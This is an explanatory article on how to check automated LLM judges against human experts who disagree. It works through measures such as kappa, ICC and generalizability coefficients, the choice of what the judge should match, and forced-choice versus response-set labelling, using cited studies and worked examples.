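# Calibrating automated judges when human experts disagree

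## Automated judges, expert raters and measures of agreement

An automated judge is an AI model that assigns scores or verdicts to pieces of work in place of a human rater. The model is usually a large language model, the kind behind chatbots. Its instructions and settings count as part of the judge, because changing them can change the scores. Researchers and companies use automated judges to grade the answers of other AI models, as well as student work, interview analyses and clinical notes. They do so mainly because experts are slow and expensive, while a judge can rate thousands of items quickly (an item is whatever receives one rating, such as an answer, an essay or a pair of answers to compare). The practice is new and growing fast. In healthcare alone, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 134 studies that used such judges: seven from 2024, 81 from 2025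 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

### The usual check

Before relying on an automated judge, researchers normally ask experts to label a set of items, run the judge on the same items, and measure how well the judge's results agree with the experts' labels. The items, labels and results together make up the calibration set. Many researchers also measure how well the experts agree with one another. If agreement between the judge and the experts is about as high as agreement among the experts, they consider that enough to let the judge score everything else alone.

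In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts labelled AI submissions on three dimensions. On each dimension, the automated judge's agreement with the experts' combined label fell within the range of agreement between pairs of experts. On memorization, for instance, the judge reached a kappa of 0.77, and pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. The researchers concluded that this "supports using the judges to score the benchmark at scale".

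For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable dynamics in AI systems, six annotators worked in pairs, with both members of a pair labelling the same 30 model responses. The judge agreed with the annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). The researchers considered these levels of agreement approximately equal. But with only 90 human–human comparisons, the kappa of 0.76 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.14, so the study was unlikely to detect a moderate difference.

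*Judge's Verdict* (2025) turns the comparison into a formal rule. A judge must first correlate well with the human consensus. It then counts as human-like if its average kappa lies within one standard deviation of the average kappa between humans. The human average was 0.80, and the judges that passed had kappas between 0.78 and 0.82.

In a hypothetical project, several experts rate an AI model's answers to hard questions on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), and an automated judge rates the same answers on the same scale. Some experts are stricter than others. Occasionally, one expert gives an answer a 2 while another gives it a 4. The project team has thousands more answers to grade and would like the judge to grade them.

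### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same score. If the judge and an expert match on 12 answers out of 20, percent agreement is 60%. But raters can agree by luck. Suppose two people each pass 90% of answers at random. Both pass an answer with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they agree 82% of the time.

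Cohen's kappa subtracts this luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved. It is negative when they agree less often than expected by chance.

Percent agreement can be high while kappa is low. Suppose the expert and the judge in the invented case only decide whether each of 100 answers is acceptable, and give the verdicts below. The counts come from *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014).

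| | Judge: acceptable | Judge: not acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: acceptable | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Expert: not acceptable | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The expert and the judge agree on 90 of the 100 answers. Chance alone would give 82% agreement, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Kappa is this low because the judge rejected only five of the ten answers that the expert rejected, as the second row shows. If those five answers were moved to the top left cell, making the counts 90, 5, 5 and 0, agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would drop to −0.05 and the judge would have rejected none of the answers that the expert rejected. If the expert and the judge had each accepted half of the answers, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

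Statisticians have long called this a paradox, and Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend a different coefficient, the B-statistic, which stays near 0.90 even in the case where the judge catches nothing. That seems a poor choice if the judge's purpose is to find bad answers. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, which deals with ratings on ordered scales, argues that the low kappa is no paradox and simply reflects the mix of cases. It recommends reporting both raw and chance-corrected figures, each with a confidence interval, along with the number of cases in each category. Because kappa depends on the mix of cases, a judge's kappa on one set of items is not comparable with the experts' kappa on another, even if everyone rated with equal care.

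In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired chatbot answers with human verdicts, and found that percent agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, and warn that a judge with "85% agreement" on this benchmark has a kappa of about 0.48. Chance can't explain the whole gap, because with three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie) and a chance level of one third, as they assume, 85% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, since their percentage leaves out the pairs that humans called a tie and so covers different items from their kappa. The advice to report kappa still stands. In the healthcare review, Li and colleagues describe a smaller gap in one study, which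 reported 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data.

### Measures for scores on a scale

Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, so on a five-point scale a 4 against a 5 counts as badly as a 1 against a 5. Quadratic weighted kappa fixes this by squaring the distance between the two scores:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average squared difference between the two raters' scores for the same item. $D_e$ is the average squared difference we would expect if their scores were paired at random. A difference of two points counts four times as much as a difference of one.

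Pearson's correlation measures something else, namely whether one rater's scores rise and fall with the other's:

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(x, y)}{s_x \, s_y}$$

The numerator of the correlation, the covariance, is the average over all items of the product of the two raters' distances from their own average scores. The denominator is the product of their standard deviations, which measure how widely each rater's scores spread around that rater's average. Because each score enters the formula only as a distance from the rater's own average, severity, a rater's general tendency to score lower or higher than others, does not affect the correlation. For example, if a judge gives every answer one point less than the expert does, that gap does not lower the correlation. But both kinds of kappa compare the scores themselves, so a difference in severity counts as disagreement.

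The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. For a single rating,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{severity}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

where the three terms, known as variance components, are the variation between items, the variation between raters in severity, and everything left over. Unlike kappa in its basic form, the ICC works for any number of raters. It also comes in several versions. ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, list ten. The "agreement" versions keep the severity term in the denominator and the "consistency" versions leave it out. There are also versions for the average of several raters, which divide the error terms by the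 number of raters and so come out higher. The choice matters a good deal: ten Hove and colleagues note that, depending on the coefficient, the verdict on one and the same dataset can run from poor to almost perfect, which leaves room for researchers to pick the flattering one.

A small example shows how much the measures can differ. An expert scores four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5. A strict judge scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an erratic judge scores them 3, 2, 5 and 4. Both judges are off by exactly one point on every answer.

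| Measure | Strict judge (1, 2, 3, 4) | Erratic judge (3, 2, 5, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | −0.33 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Pearson's correlation | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| ICC, agreement version | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| ICC, consistency version | 1.00 | 0.60 |

(The last column takes the difference in severity as zero, because the erratic judge and the expert have the same average.) The strict judge is perfect by correlation but looks useless by percent agreement. Which measure is the better guide depends on the job. If the team only wants to rank answers, the strict judge is ideal. If it wants to release every answer that scores 4 or more, the strict judge will hold back answers that the expert would have passed. Weighted kappa and the agreement version of the ICC give similar values, and with many items they converge. Stanford AIMS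 Lab's *Reliability* describes quadratic weighted kappa as, in effect, an estimate of the intraclass correlation.

### How well experts agree

The experts in the studies above agreed fairly well, with kappas mostly around 0.75 or higher. Experts often agree less well on tasks that call for more interpretation.

Globerson, Keeling and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure workplace skills such as collaboration. For *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*, they had 188 people aged 18 to 25 work through group tasks with AI teammates in half-hour chats, which produced 373 usable conversations. Two pedagogical raters from New York University scored conversations from 1 to 4 for conflict resolution and project management, or marked them as having too little evidence to score. Both raters rated about a quarter of the conversations, somewhat over 90. Their agreement ranged from 0.45 to 0.64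 "even after several rounds of rater calibration", measured by plain kappa for the decision whether to give a score and quadratic weighted kappa for the scores themselves.

The automated judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, so Globerson and colleagues used only automated raters for the analyses that followed. They report that results with human ratings looked similar. The comparison slightly favored the judge, because its conversation scores came from a regression model fitted to ratings from these same experts, although each conversation was left out of the fitting when the model was tested on it.

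The same team also scored creative work by school students. On 180 held-out submissions, the judge and the human raters reached a kappa of 0.66 on individual items, each worth 0 to 2 points, and their total scores had a correlation of 0.88. The correlation is bound to look better because errors cancel when many items are added up, and because correlation ignores any difference in severity. It is a fair measure of how well the judge ranks students, but a much weaker guide to whether any one item has the right score.

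*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with eight mathematics teachers. Five AI models wrote one-sentence interpretations of what the speaker was trying to express. Four trained evaluators rated a sample of 60 of these sentences from 1 to 5 on accuracy, nuance and coherence, with three evaluators per sentence. The ICC for a single evaluator was 0.55 for accuracy and 0.49 for the other two criteria, so about half of the variation in one evaluator's scores reflected a shared view of how the sentences differed. The ICC for the average of three evaluators was higher, between 0.74 and 0.78.

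It is safer to read these figures as "about a half" than to two decimal places. Han and colleagues used a consistency version of the ICC, which doesn't count differences in rater severity as error and assumes that the same raters score every item. Their evaluators rotated, however, and ten Hove and colleagues warn against treating such incomplete designs as complete.

The judge in this study also illustrates the problem of severity. Its composite scores, averaged by model, had a moderate rank correlation of 0.60 with the evaluators' scores, though this is weak evidence because there were only five models. The judge scored all five higher than the evaluators did, by an average of 0.9 points on the five-point scale, a difference that the ranking alone would not show. Some of that difference may come from the criteria, since the judge scored faithfulness and correctness while the humans scored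 accuracy and nuance.

For comparison, *Measuring what matters in healthcare*, a guide to building clinical instruments, cites a standard that treats an ICC or weighted kappa of 0.70 as sufficient. Single raters in both studies fall short of that. These raters had training, written criteria and, in the first study, repeated practice together, so their disagreement should not be attributed to carelessness. Competent people can differ on how well someone handled a conflict or how much nuance a sentence preserves.

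### Reliability, validity and the meaning of a low figure

All of these measures concern reliability, which is whether another rating of the same item would give the same result. They don't establish validity, which is whether the rating measures the right thing. A judge can be reliable and wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small model from 2025, had a test–retest reliability of 0.99 when it judged the same pairs again. It also had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges, meaning that its verdicts depended on where an answer appeared in the pair. The share of wins for one position was 19 percentage points away from an even split. Repeating the ratings would never reveal this bias, because the bias repeats too. A judge's agreement with experts is better evidence than its agreement with itself, but it can't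 reveal errors they share. If the experts and the judge all reward confident prose over correct content, they will agree very well. It is also possible that experts who disagree are each attending to something that matters.

A judge's agreement with experts is hard to interpret when the experts' agreement with each other is this low. Suppose that in the invented case the experts agree with each other at a weighted kappa of 0.55, and the judge also agrees with them at 0.55. The judge may be like one more expert, right about as often and erratic about as often. But it may instead be perfectly consistent and measure something slightly different, such as how polished an answer is. A kappa of 1 is the wrong standard for the judge, because even a flawless judge could not fully agree with labels that conflict with one another.

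The agreement rate also depends on which expert labels the judge has to match. In one study that Li and colleagues reviewed, a judge matched at least one expert on 83% of items but matched the majority of the experts on 51%.

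## Decide what the judge should match

In a healthcare study that Li and colleagues reviewed, the judge matched at least one expert on 83% of items and the majority on 51%. If both figures cover the same items, the judge matched at least one expert but not the majority on 32%, and no expert on 17%. The 32% counts as error if the judge is meant to give the majority's verdict, but not if any competent opinion is acceptable.

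Requiring the judge to match at least one expert is a lenient standard, and it gets more lenient as the panel grows. On a yes/no question, the judge cannot fail if even one expert dissents. A high figure shows little more than that the judge rarely gives a verdict no expert would defend.

### Possible targets

Suppose three experts in the invented project score one answer 2, 4 and 4. The average over every expert the team would have accepted is 3.0, though in practice nobody would know this, and the answer later turns out to be wrong. Each possible target then favors a different judge.

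| Target | Value for this answer | Judge that looks best |
|---|---|---|
| One named expert, who gave a 2 | 2 | One that gives 2 |
| Majority of the panel | 4 | One that gives 4 |
| Average of the panel | 3.3 | One that gives 3.3 |
| Average of all acceptable experts | 3.0 | One that gives 3 |
| Spread of opinion in the panel | One third give 2, two thirds give 4 | One that predicts this split |
| Later outcome | The answer was wrong | One that gives 1 |

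A team's choice of measure sometimes sets the judge's target without the team noticing. Suppose three experts rate an answer 4, 4 and 2. A judge that gives it a 4 matches two of them exactly, while a judge that gives it the average, 3.3, matches none. But the average squared distance from the experts' ratings is 1.33 for the 4 and only 0.89 for the 3.3. Counting exact matches therefore pushes the judge toward the majority rating, while using squared distance pushes it toward the average.

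A single named expert is the right target when that person's judgment is what counts, as with a chief examiner whose marking sets the standard or a lawyer who has to sign off on the answers. Other experts' disagreement then hardly matters, although the named expert's own inconsistency still does. The judge will also reproduce that person's quirks.

The panel's average or majority is a suitable target when these particular people have the authority to decide, as a prize jury does. A majority works well for yes/no rulings, but there may not be one on a five-point scale, since three experts can easily give a 2, a 3 and a 4.

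Most projects are in a different position. The team picked three experts who were available, and would have been just as happy with three others of the same standard. In that case the sensible target is the average score an item would get from all acceptable experts, which is called its true score. The name is a little misleading, because all acceptable experts can share a mistake. The panel's average is only an estimate of the true score, and a rough one if the panel is small. (Whether the experts stand only for themselves or for a wider pool also affects how many of them the team needs.)

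The team also has to say which population of raters counts as acceptable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) gives examples: all the users of a system in one region, a demographic group, or licensed radiologists. These groups could give the same item quite different average ratings.

The spread of expert opinion is worth matching when a minority view would change the decision. If two doctors in ten consider a piece of medical advice dangerous, an average score of 4 hides a warning the hospital needs. Such a judge would predict what share of experts would give each score. Checking its predictions takes many more experts per item, because with only three, the share giving any score can only be zero, one third, two thirds or one.

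### Checking the judge against an outcome

Of these targets, only an outcome can show that the experts are wrong. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate seven aspects of teaching and learning in transcript segments from primary school mathematics lessons in four US school districts. Trained experts had already rated the same lessons. The dataset also included an outcome, a value-added measure for each teacher. It estimates how much more or less the teacher's students progressed over a year than their earlier results and circumstances would predict.

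To compare a model with the experts, Hardy and Kim took pairs of lessons and checked whether both put the same lesson ahead. They then did the same for the model and student learning. Kendall's tau summarizes the result:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

This version of tau assumes no ties. Four lessons make six pairs, so a model that orders five pairs as the experts do and reverses one has a tau of (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

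Models that agreed more with the experts were not correspondingly better at tracking student learning, and in many cases their ratings were more negatively associated with it. A team that chose its judge by agreement with experts could therefore have chosen one that was worse at recognizing lessons where children learned more.

Combining the models didn't help either. Their ratings correlated more with one another than with the experts' ratings, so they probably shared many errors. Hardy and Kim tried accepting only unanimous verdicts and giving more weight to models with better benchmark scores, but both methods made the misalignment with learning worse. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the misalignment, so switching to another of the 16 models would probably not have fixed much.

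The comparison is rough. The experts watched videos, while the models read transcripts. The value-added measure covers a teacher's whole year, while a model's rating covers part of one lesson. Under these conditions, even a very good judge's ratings would be only weakly associated with learning, which is why Hardy and Kim compare the models with simple predictors such as a teacher's years of experience. But this kind of noise pulls an association toward zero and would push it below zero only by chance, so it is a less likely explanation for the negative results.

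In the invented project, the outcome might be whether the person who used an answer solved their problem. Outcomes like this usually arrive late, cover few items and depend on more than the answer, so most teams will have to calibrate against experts and use outcomes as an occasional check on both the judge and the experts.

### Why experts disagree

Suppose two experts give the same answer a 2 and a 4. One of them may have made a mistake, such as missing a sentence or clicking the wrong number. The rubric (the written scoring criteria) may be unclear, so that one expert scores factual accuracy and the other scores usefulness. The item may be ambiguous. If a user asks whether a painkiller is safe without mentioning any other illness, an answer can be fine for one patient and bad for another. Or the experts may understand both the question and the rubric but disagree on principle, because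 one thinks a good answer should tell the user to see a doctor and the other thinks this is usually padding.

The workshop paper *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* makes a similar distinction between items and rubrics. It calls a task ambiguous if the instruction lacks the context needed to work out what a speaker meant, and vague if a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined. The distinction is useful because adding context fixes one item, while improving a definition can fix hundreds.

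The team can't tell from the scores alone why experts disagree, because a split between a 2 and a 4 looks the same whatever the cause. Four other kinds of evidence are fairly easy to collect on a sample of disputed items, and the table gives the result to expect from each.

| Cause | Same expert rates the item again | Written reasons | Clearer rubric or added context | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
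| Slip | The score usually moves | The reason doesn't fit the score, or overlooks something | Little change | The expert corrects the score at once |
| Unclear rubric | The score mostly holds | Experts define the criterion differently | A better definition reduces disagreement on many items | Experts agree once they settle the definition |
| Ambiguous item | The score may flip | Experts assume different facts | Added context reduces disagreement on that item | Experts accept that both readings are possible |
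| Principled difference | The score holds | Experts cite the same facts but weigh them differently | Disagreement remains | Experts understand each other and keep their scores |

Re-rating works best when the expert waits at least a week and can't see the earlier score, so that they don't just repeat it from memory. But an expert with an outdated belief about a drug will give the same wrong score twice, which looks just like a principled difference. Written reasons or a discussion would expose the mistake, so re-rating shouldn't be the only evidence.

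*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) shows one way to collect reasons. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better of two AI answers in their own field and explained their choices, and an AI judge did the same. The experts and the judge also answered narrower questions, such as which answer was more accurate, clearer or better tailored to the person. On overall preference, the experts agreed with the judge 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Agreement varied across the narrower questions.

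The narrower questions are useful even in a project that only needs an overall score. Two experts can agree that answer A is more accurate and answer B more encouraging, and still prefer different answers. When that happens, they are weighing accuracy and encouragement differently, and neither has made a mistake.

### When averaging makes sense

Averaging experts' scores is easiest to defend when they disagree because of slips. If the slips are independent and equally likely to go in either direction, averaging four experts' scores cuts the variance from slips to a quarter of a single expert's. But averaging doesn't remove slips that all go the same way. If tired experts tend to overlook errors in long answers, their average score for those answers will be too high.

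When the rubric is unclear, the average score can combine judgments of different qualities. If half the experts score accuracy and half score usefulness, an accurate but useless answer gets a middling score, which describes neither quality. The team should clarify the rubric and have the experts score again, or collect separate scores for accuracy and usefulness.

For ambiguous items, averaging the experts' ratings is reasonable if the experts split between interpretations in about the same proportions as the people who will use the answers. Teams usually don't know whether this is true, so adding the missing context is better if they can find it. Otherwise, the item may belong in a separate category.

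When experts disagree on principle, averaging their scores means deciding whose standards count and by how much. A team may reasonably give every qualified expert equal weight. But if cautious and permissive experts differ by two points, the average depends heavily on how many of each the team happened to recruit. The team should at least look at the two groups' scores separately before combining them.

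### Keeping disagreement or resolving it

Some researchers think labels should preserve disagreement. Guerdan and colleagues describe a "perspectivist turn" in language research, whose supporters use disagreement as information for training and evaluating models instead of treating it as noise, as older practice did. Their case is strong when experts disagree on principle. If four experts in ten consider an answer harmful, a majority label marks it harmless, and a judge calibrated on such labels will learn to ignore the objection. Keeping all the scores also lets users apply their own thresholds later.

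A file of raw scores preserves slips and misunderstandings as well as considered opinions. Someone also has to decide eventually whether to release the answer. If the team doesn't say how to combine conflicting views, whoever writes the analysis code will end up choosing the method.

The case for discussion is that one expert often has information the others lack. If one expert notices a wrong dose and points it out, the others will want to change their scores. Discussion also shows where the rubric is unclear, and the team can add the experts' explanations to the judge's instructions. The team ends up with a single label and the reasons for it.

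But a senior or confident expert may pressure the others into agreeing, and a different panel might then reach the opposite consensus. Scores given after a discussion are also no longer independent, so their agreement is weak evidence of how reliable one expert would be alone. Discussion doesn't always produce close agreement, either. The two raters in the workplace skills study still agreed only moderately after several rounds of practice together.

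A sensible compromise is to have the experts score alone first and save those scores permanently. They can then discuss the disputed items, changing a score only if they find a slip or a misreading, or learn a new fact. They record any remaining disagreement and the reasons for it. This takes more expert time, so a team with a small budget might discuss only the items where scores differ by two points or more. It should also discuss a few items the experts agreed on, because they can agree by making the same mistake.

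### How forced choices create disagreement

Experts can also appear to disagree when they don't. Judge validation usually relies on forced choice, where each rater must pick exactly one option even if several seem reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues propose that raters instead mark every option that could reasonably apply, and call the result a response set. A yes/no question has three possible response sets: only yes, only no, and both.

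Suppose two experts must judge whether an answer is acceptable, and both think either verdict would be reasonable. If each picks yes or no at random, the chance that they pick differently is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so they will appear to disagree on half of such answers even though their opinions are identical. With response sets, which let experts mark every verdict they consider reasonable, both would mark yes and no every time.

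Guerdan and colleagues turn this into a model of how opinions become labels. It starts with each expert's response set, which contains the labels the expert would accept after careful thought. For example, 40% of the experts might accept only "yes" for a given answer, 30% only "no", and 30% either.

The error matrix gives the probability that an expert who holds one response set reports another. If a fifth of the experts who would accept either verdict overlook the case for no and report only yes, the reported shares are 46% only yes, 30% only no and 24% either.

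The forced-choice matrix gives the probability that an expert with a certain response set picks each option. Experts with one option in their set pick that option. If the experts who accept either verdict split evenly, another 12% go to yes and 12% to no. The observed labels are therefore 58% yes and 42% no. In matrix form, with $\boldsymbol{\theta}^*$ for the considered response sets, $\mathbf{E}$ for the error matrix, $\mathbf{F}$ for the forced-choice matrix and $\mathbf{O}$ for the observed labels:

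$$\mathbf{O} = \mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{E}\,\boldsymbol{\theta}^*$$

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.58\\0.42\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0 & 0.5\\0 & 1 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0 & 0.2\\0 & 1 & 0\\0 & 0 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.40\\0.30\\0.30\end{pmatrix}$$

A more polarized answer, for which 58% of the experts accept only yes, 42% accept only no, and nobody makes a slip, would produce exactly the same labels. But only 42% of the experts think it would be reasonable to reject the polarized answer, compared with 60% for the answer in the equation (30% who accept only no and 30% who accept either). If the team wants to hold back every answer that at least half of the experts think it would be reasonable to reject, it should hold back the answer in the equation and not the polarized one. But it can't tell them apart from the labels.

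Recruiting more experts wouldn't help. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even if raters make no mistakes, infinitely many distributions of response sets fit the same forced-choice labels, unless the task tells raters what to do when several options seem reasonable. The simplest fix is to give raters that instruction, for instance by adding a "maybe" option and telling them to choose it whenever both yes and no are reasonable.

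The model assumes that all raters have the same error and forced-choice probabilities for an item, which is doubtful for expert panels. When unsure, strict experts probably choose the lower rating and lenient experts the higher one. This habit may explain some of the apparent difference in severity between them.

### The toxicity experiment

Guerdan and colleagues tested whether forced choice leads people to pick the wrong judge. One of their 11 rating tasks used Civil Comments, a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. They made this test deliberately hard by sampling 200 comments with low agreement among the human raters. Eight commercial models served as judges. The researchers used one prompt to get the single best option among very toxic, toxic and not toxic, and another to get all the options that could reasonably apply. They sampled each judge ten times per comment.

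The raters had only made forced choices, so the researchers had to reconstruct the human response sets. They assumed that some share of the raters who hadn't called a comment toxic would have accepted "toxic" as a reasonable answer, and they repeated the analysis with different values for that share. If 40% of people call a comment toxic and the assumed share is 0.3, the proportion who find "toxic" reasonable is 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.58. A moderator who removes comments when at least half of people find "toxic" reasonable would keep this comment based on the forced-choice figure but remove it based on the reconstructed one.

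The researchers scored each judge by how often its ratings led to the same decision as the human ratings on whether to keep or remove a comment. In the August 2025 version of the paper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first of the eight judges by agreement with the forced-choice labels, but its decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones than those of Mistral Small, which ranked seventh. In the NeurIPS conference version, which covers nine models, Guerdan and colleagues found a largest shortfall of 31% across the 11 tasks. In a milder example from the documentation for Guerdan's code, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranks fourth under forced choice.

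These models are old by now, but the problem lies in the labels, so newer models don't remove it. The reconstruction is the weaker point, because nobody asked the human raters which options they found reasonable. Mistral Small is the best judge only if the assumption about those raters is roughly right. The researchers did collect response sets from the judges, and these show more directly that judges differ in how they handle doubt. In a task about the fluency of summaries, when judges called a summary not fluent, some would also have accepted "fluent" about 10% of the time, and others up to 53%. Forced choice doesn't always mislead. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, choosing by Cohen's kappa gave the same judge as choosing by one of the measures based on response sets.

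A team that already has forced-choice labels can still use them. Guerdan and colleagues suggest collecting both forced choices and response sets for a small part of the data, then using those pairs to estimate how response sets turn into forced choices. In their experiments, about 100 pairs worked almost as well as knowing this relationship completely. That is probably optimistic for real experts, because the simulated raters all followed one fixed pattern and real ones may not.

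The five-point scale in the invented project allows 31 different response sets, which is a practical difficulty. Guerdan and colleagues had the same problem and reduced their five-point ratings to two categories, counting scores of 4 and 5 as positive. A team that wants to keep the full scale could ask each expert for a best score and for the lowest and highest scores they would consider reasonable, which leaves only 15 possible ranges. If one expert gives a best score of 2 and a range of 2 to 4, and another gives a best score of 5 and a range of 3 to 5, their best scores are three points apart, but both would accept a 3 or a 4.

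## Split the experts' disagreement into its sources

Re-rating, written reasons and discussion can show why experts disagree about a particular answer. To decide how much to trust the experts' scores, the team also needs to know how much each source of disagreement contributes across all the answers. The team can estimate this with generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement.

Generalizability theory splits the error in a score into its sources. This helps the team because strict experts and careless reading both cause errors but need different remedies. Older test theory treats every score as a true score plus a single error, so it can't separate the two. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, trace generalizability theory to the 1930s and 1940s, when a few researchers began to apply analysis of variance to test scores. Lee Cronbach and colleagues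 developed the full theory in a 1972 book, and Robert Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) became a widely used textbook.

In generalizability theory, a facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as which expert did the rating. A G-study (generalizability study) estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. A D-study (decision study) uses those estimates to predict how reliable another design, such as a larger panel, would be.

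### The model

In the simplest design, every expert rates every item, which is called a crossed design. The score that expert $e$ gives to item $i$ is then a sum of five parts:

$$X_{ie} = \mu + \nu_i + \nu_e + \nu_{ie} + \varepsilon_{ie}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all items and all acceptable experts, $\nu_i$ is the distance of the item's true score from that average, and $\nu_e$ is the expert's severity. The term $\nu_{ie}$ is the expert's lasting opinion of this particular item, beyond their general severity. The term $\varepsilon_{ie}$ is momentary inconsistency, which would differ if the expert rated the item again.

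Suppose the overall average is 3.2 and an answer's true score is 4.1, which is 0.9 higher. A strict expert takes 0.4 off every answer. They take another 0.5 off this one because they think it should have told the user to see a doctor, and 0.2 because they are tired. The expert's score is 3.2 + 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 3.0.

The model assumes that the parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

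$$\sigma^2(X) = \sigma^2_i + \sigma^2_e + \sigma^2_{ie} + \sigma^2_{\varepsilon}$$

These four terms are the variance components. (Textbooks usually write $p$, for person, instead of the first $i$, because schools mostly measure students and "items" are the test questions.) Suppose a G-study in the invented project gives the following values. The last column is the square root of the variance, which is easier to picture because it is in points on the five-point scale.

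| Component | Source | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score, $\sigma^2_i$ | Real differences between answers | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Expert severity, $\sigma^2_e$ | Some experts score lower on everything | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Stable item-by-expert disagreement, $\sigma^2_{ie}$ | An expert lastingly likes or dislikes a particular answer | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Momentary inconsistency, $\sigma^2_{\varepsilon}$ | The same expert would score the answer differently another time | 0.15 | 0.39 |
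| Total | | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Slips count as momentary inconsistency. Differences of principle count as stable disagreement, as do outdated beliefs and personal interpretations of the rubric if the expert holds them consistently. An error that all the experts share counts as part of the true score.

### Two coefficients

How reliable the scores are depends on whether the team needs their level or only their ranking. Suppose $n$ experts each rate every answer once, and the team takes the average. If the level matters, every source of disagreement counts, and the error variance is

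$$\sigma^2_{\text{level}} = \frac{\sigma^2_e + \sigma^2_{ie} + \sigma^2_{\varepsilon}}{n}$$

If only the ranking matters, severity drops out, because the same experts rated every answer. What remains is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{ranking}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{ie} + \sigma^2_{\varepsilon}}{n}$$

Each error variance has its own coefficient, which is the share of the variance that comes from true scores. The generalizability coefficient, $E\rho^2$, is for ranking, and the dependability coefficient, $\Phi$, is for level:

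$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_i}{\sigma^2_i + \sigma^2_{\text{ranking}}} \qquad\qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_i}{\sigma^2_i + \sigma^2_{\text{level}}}$$

For a single expert in the invented project, the generalizability coefficient is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.40) = 0.56 and the dependability coefficient is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.50) = 0.50. With three experts, the errors shrink to 0.40 / 3 = 0.133 and 0.50 / 3 = 0.167, so the coefficients rise to 0.50 / 0.633 = 0.79 and 0.50 / 0.667 = 0.75.

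The generalizability coefficient is also roughly the correlation to expect between two separate panels of the same size, so two single experts should correlate at about 0.56, and the averages of two three-expert panels at about 0.79. For one expert, the two coefficients are the consistency and agreement versions of the intraclass correlation.

Differences in severity cancel only if the same experts rate every answer. If each answer goes to a different set of experts, one answer may get a strict panel and another a lenient one, which can change their order. This is a nested design, and in its simplest form the two coefficients are equal. A team that splits its answers among experts to save time should therefore use 0.50 for a single score, even if it only wants a ranking.

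### Estimating the components by hand

The components can be worked out from a small table of ratings. Suppose three experts each rate the same five answers once.

| Answer | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

Expert 1 is strict and Expert 3 is lenient. They also rank B and E differently, with Expert 1 preferring B and Expert 3 preferring E.

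The method, which NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* (2025) sets out in full, begins with three sums of squares. (NCME is the National Council on Measurement in Education, a US professional body.)

1. For answers, take each answer's distance from the overall average, square it, add up the squares and multiply by the number of experts: 3 × (0² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 12.
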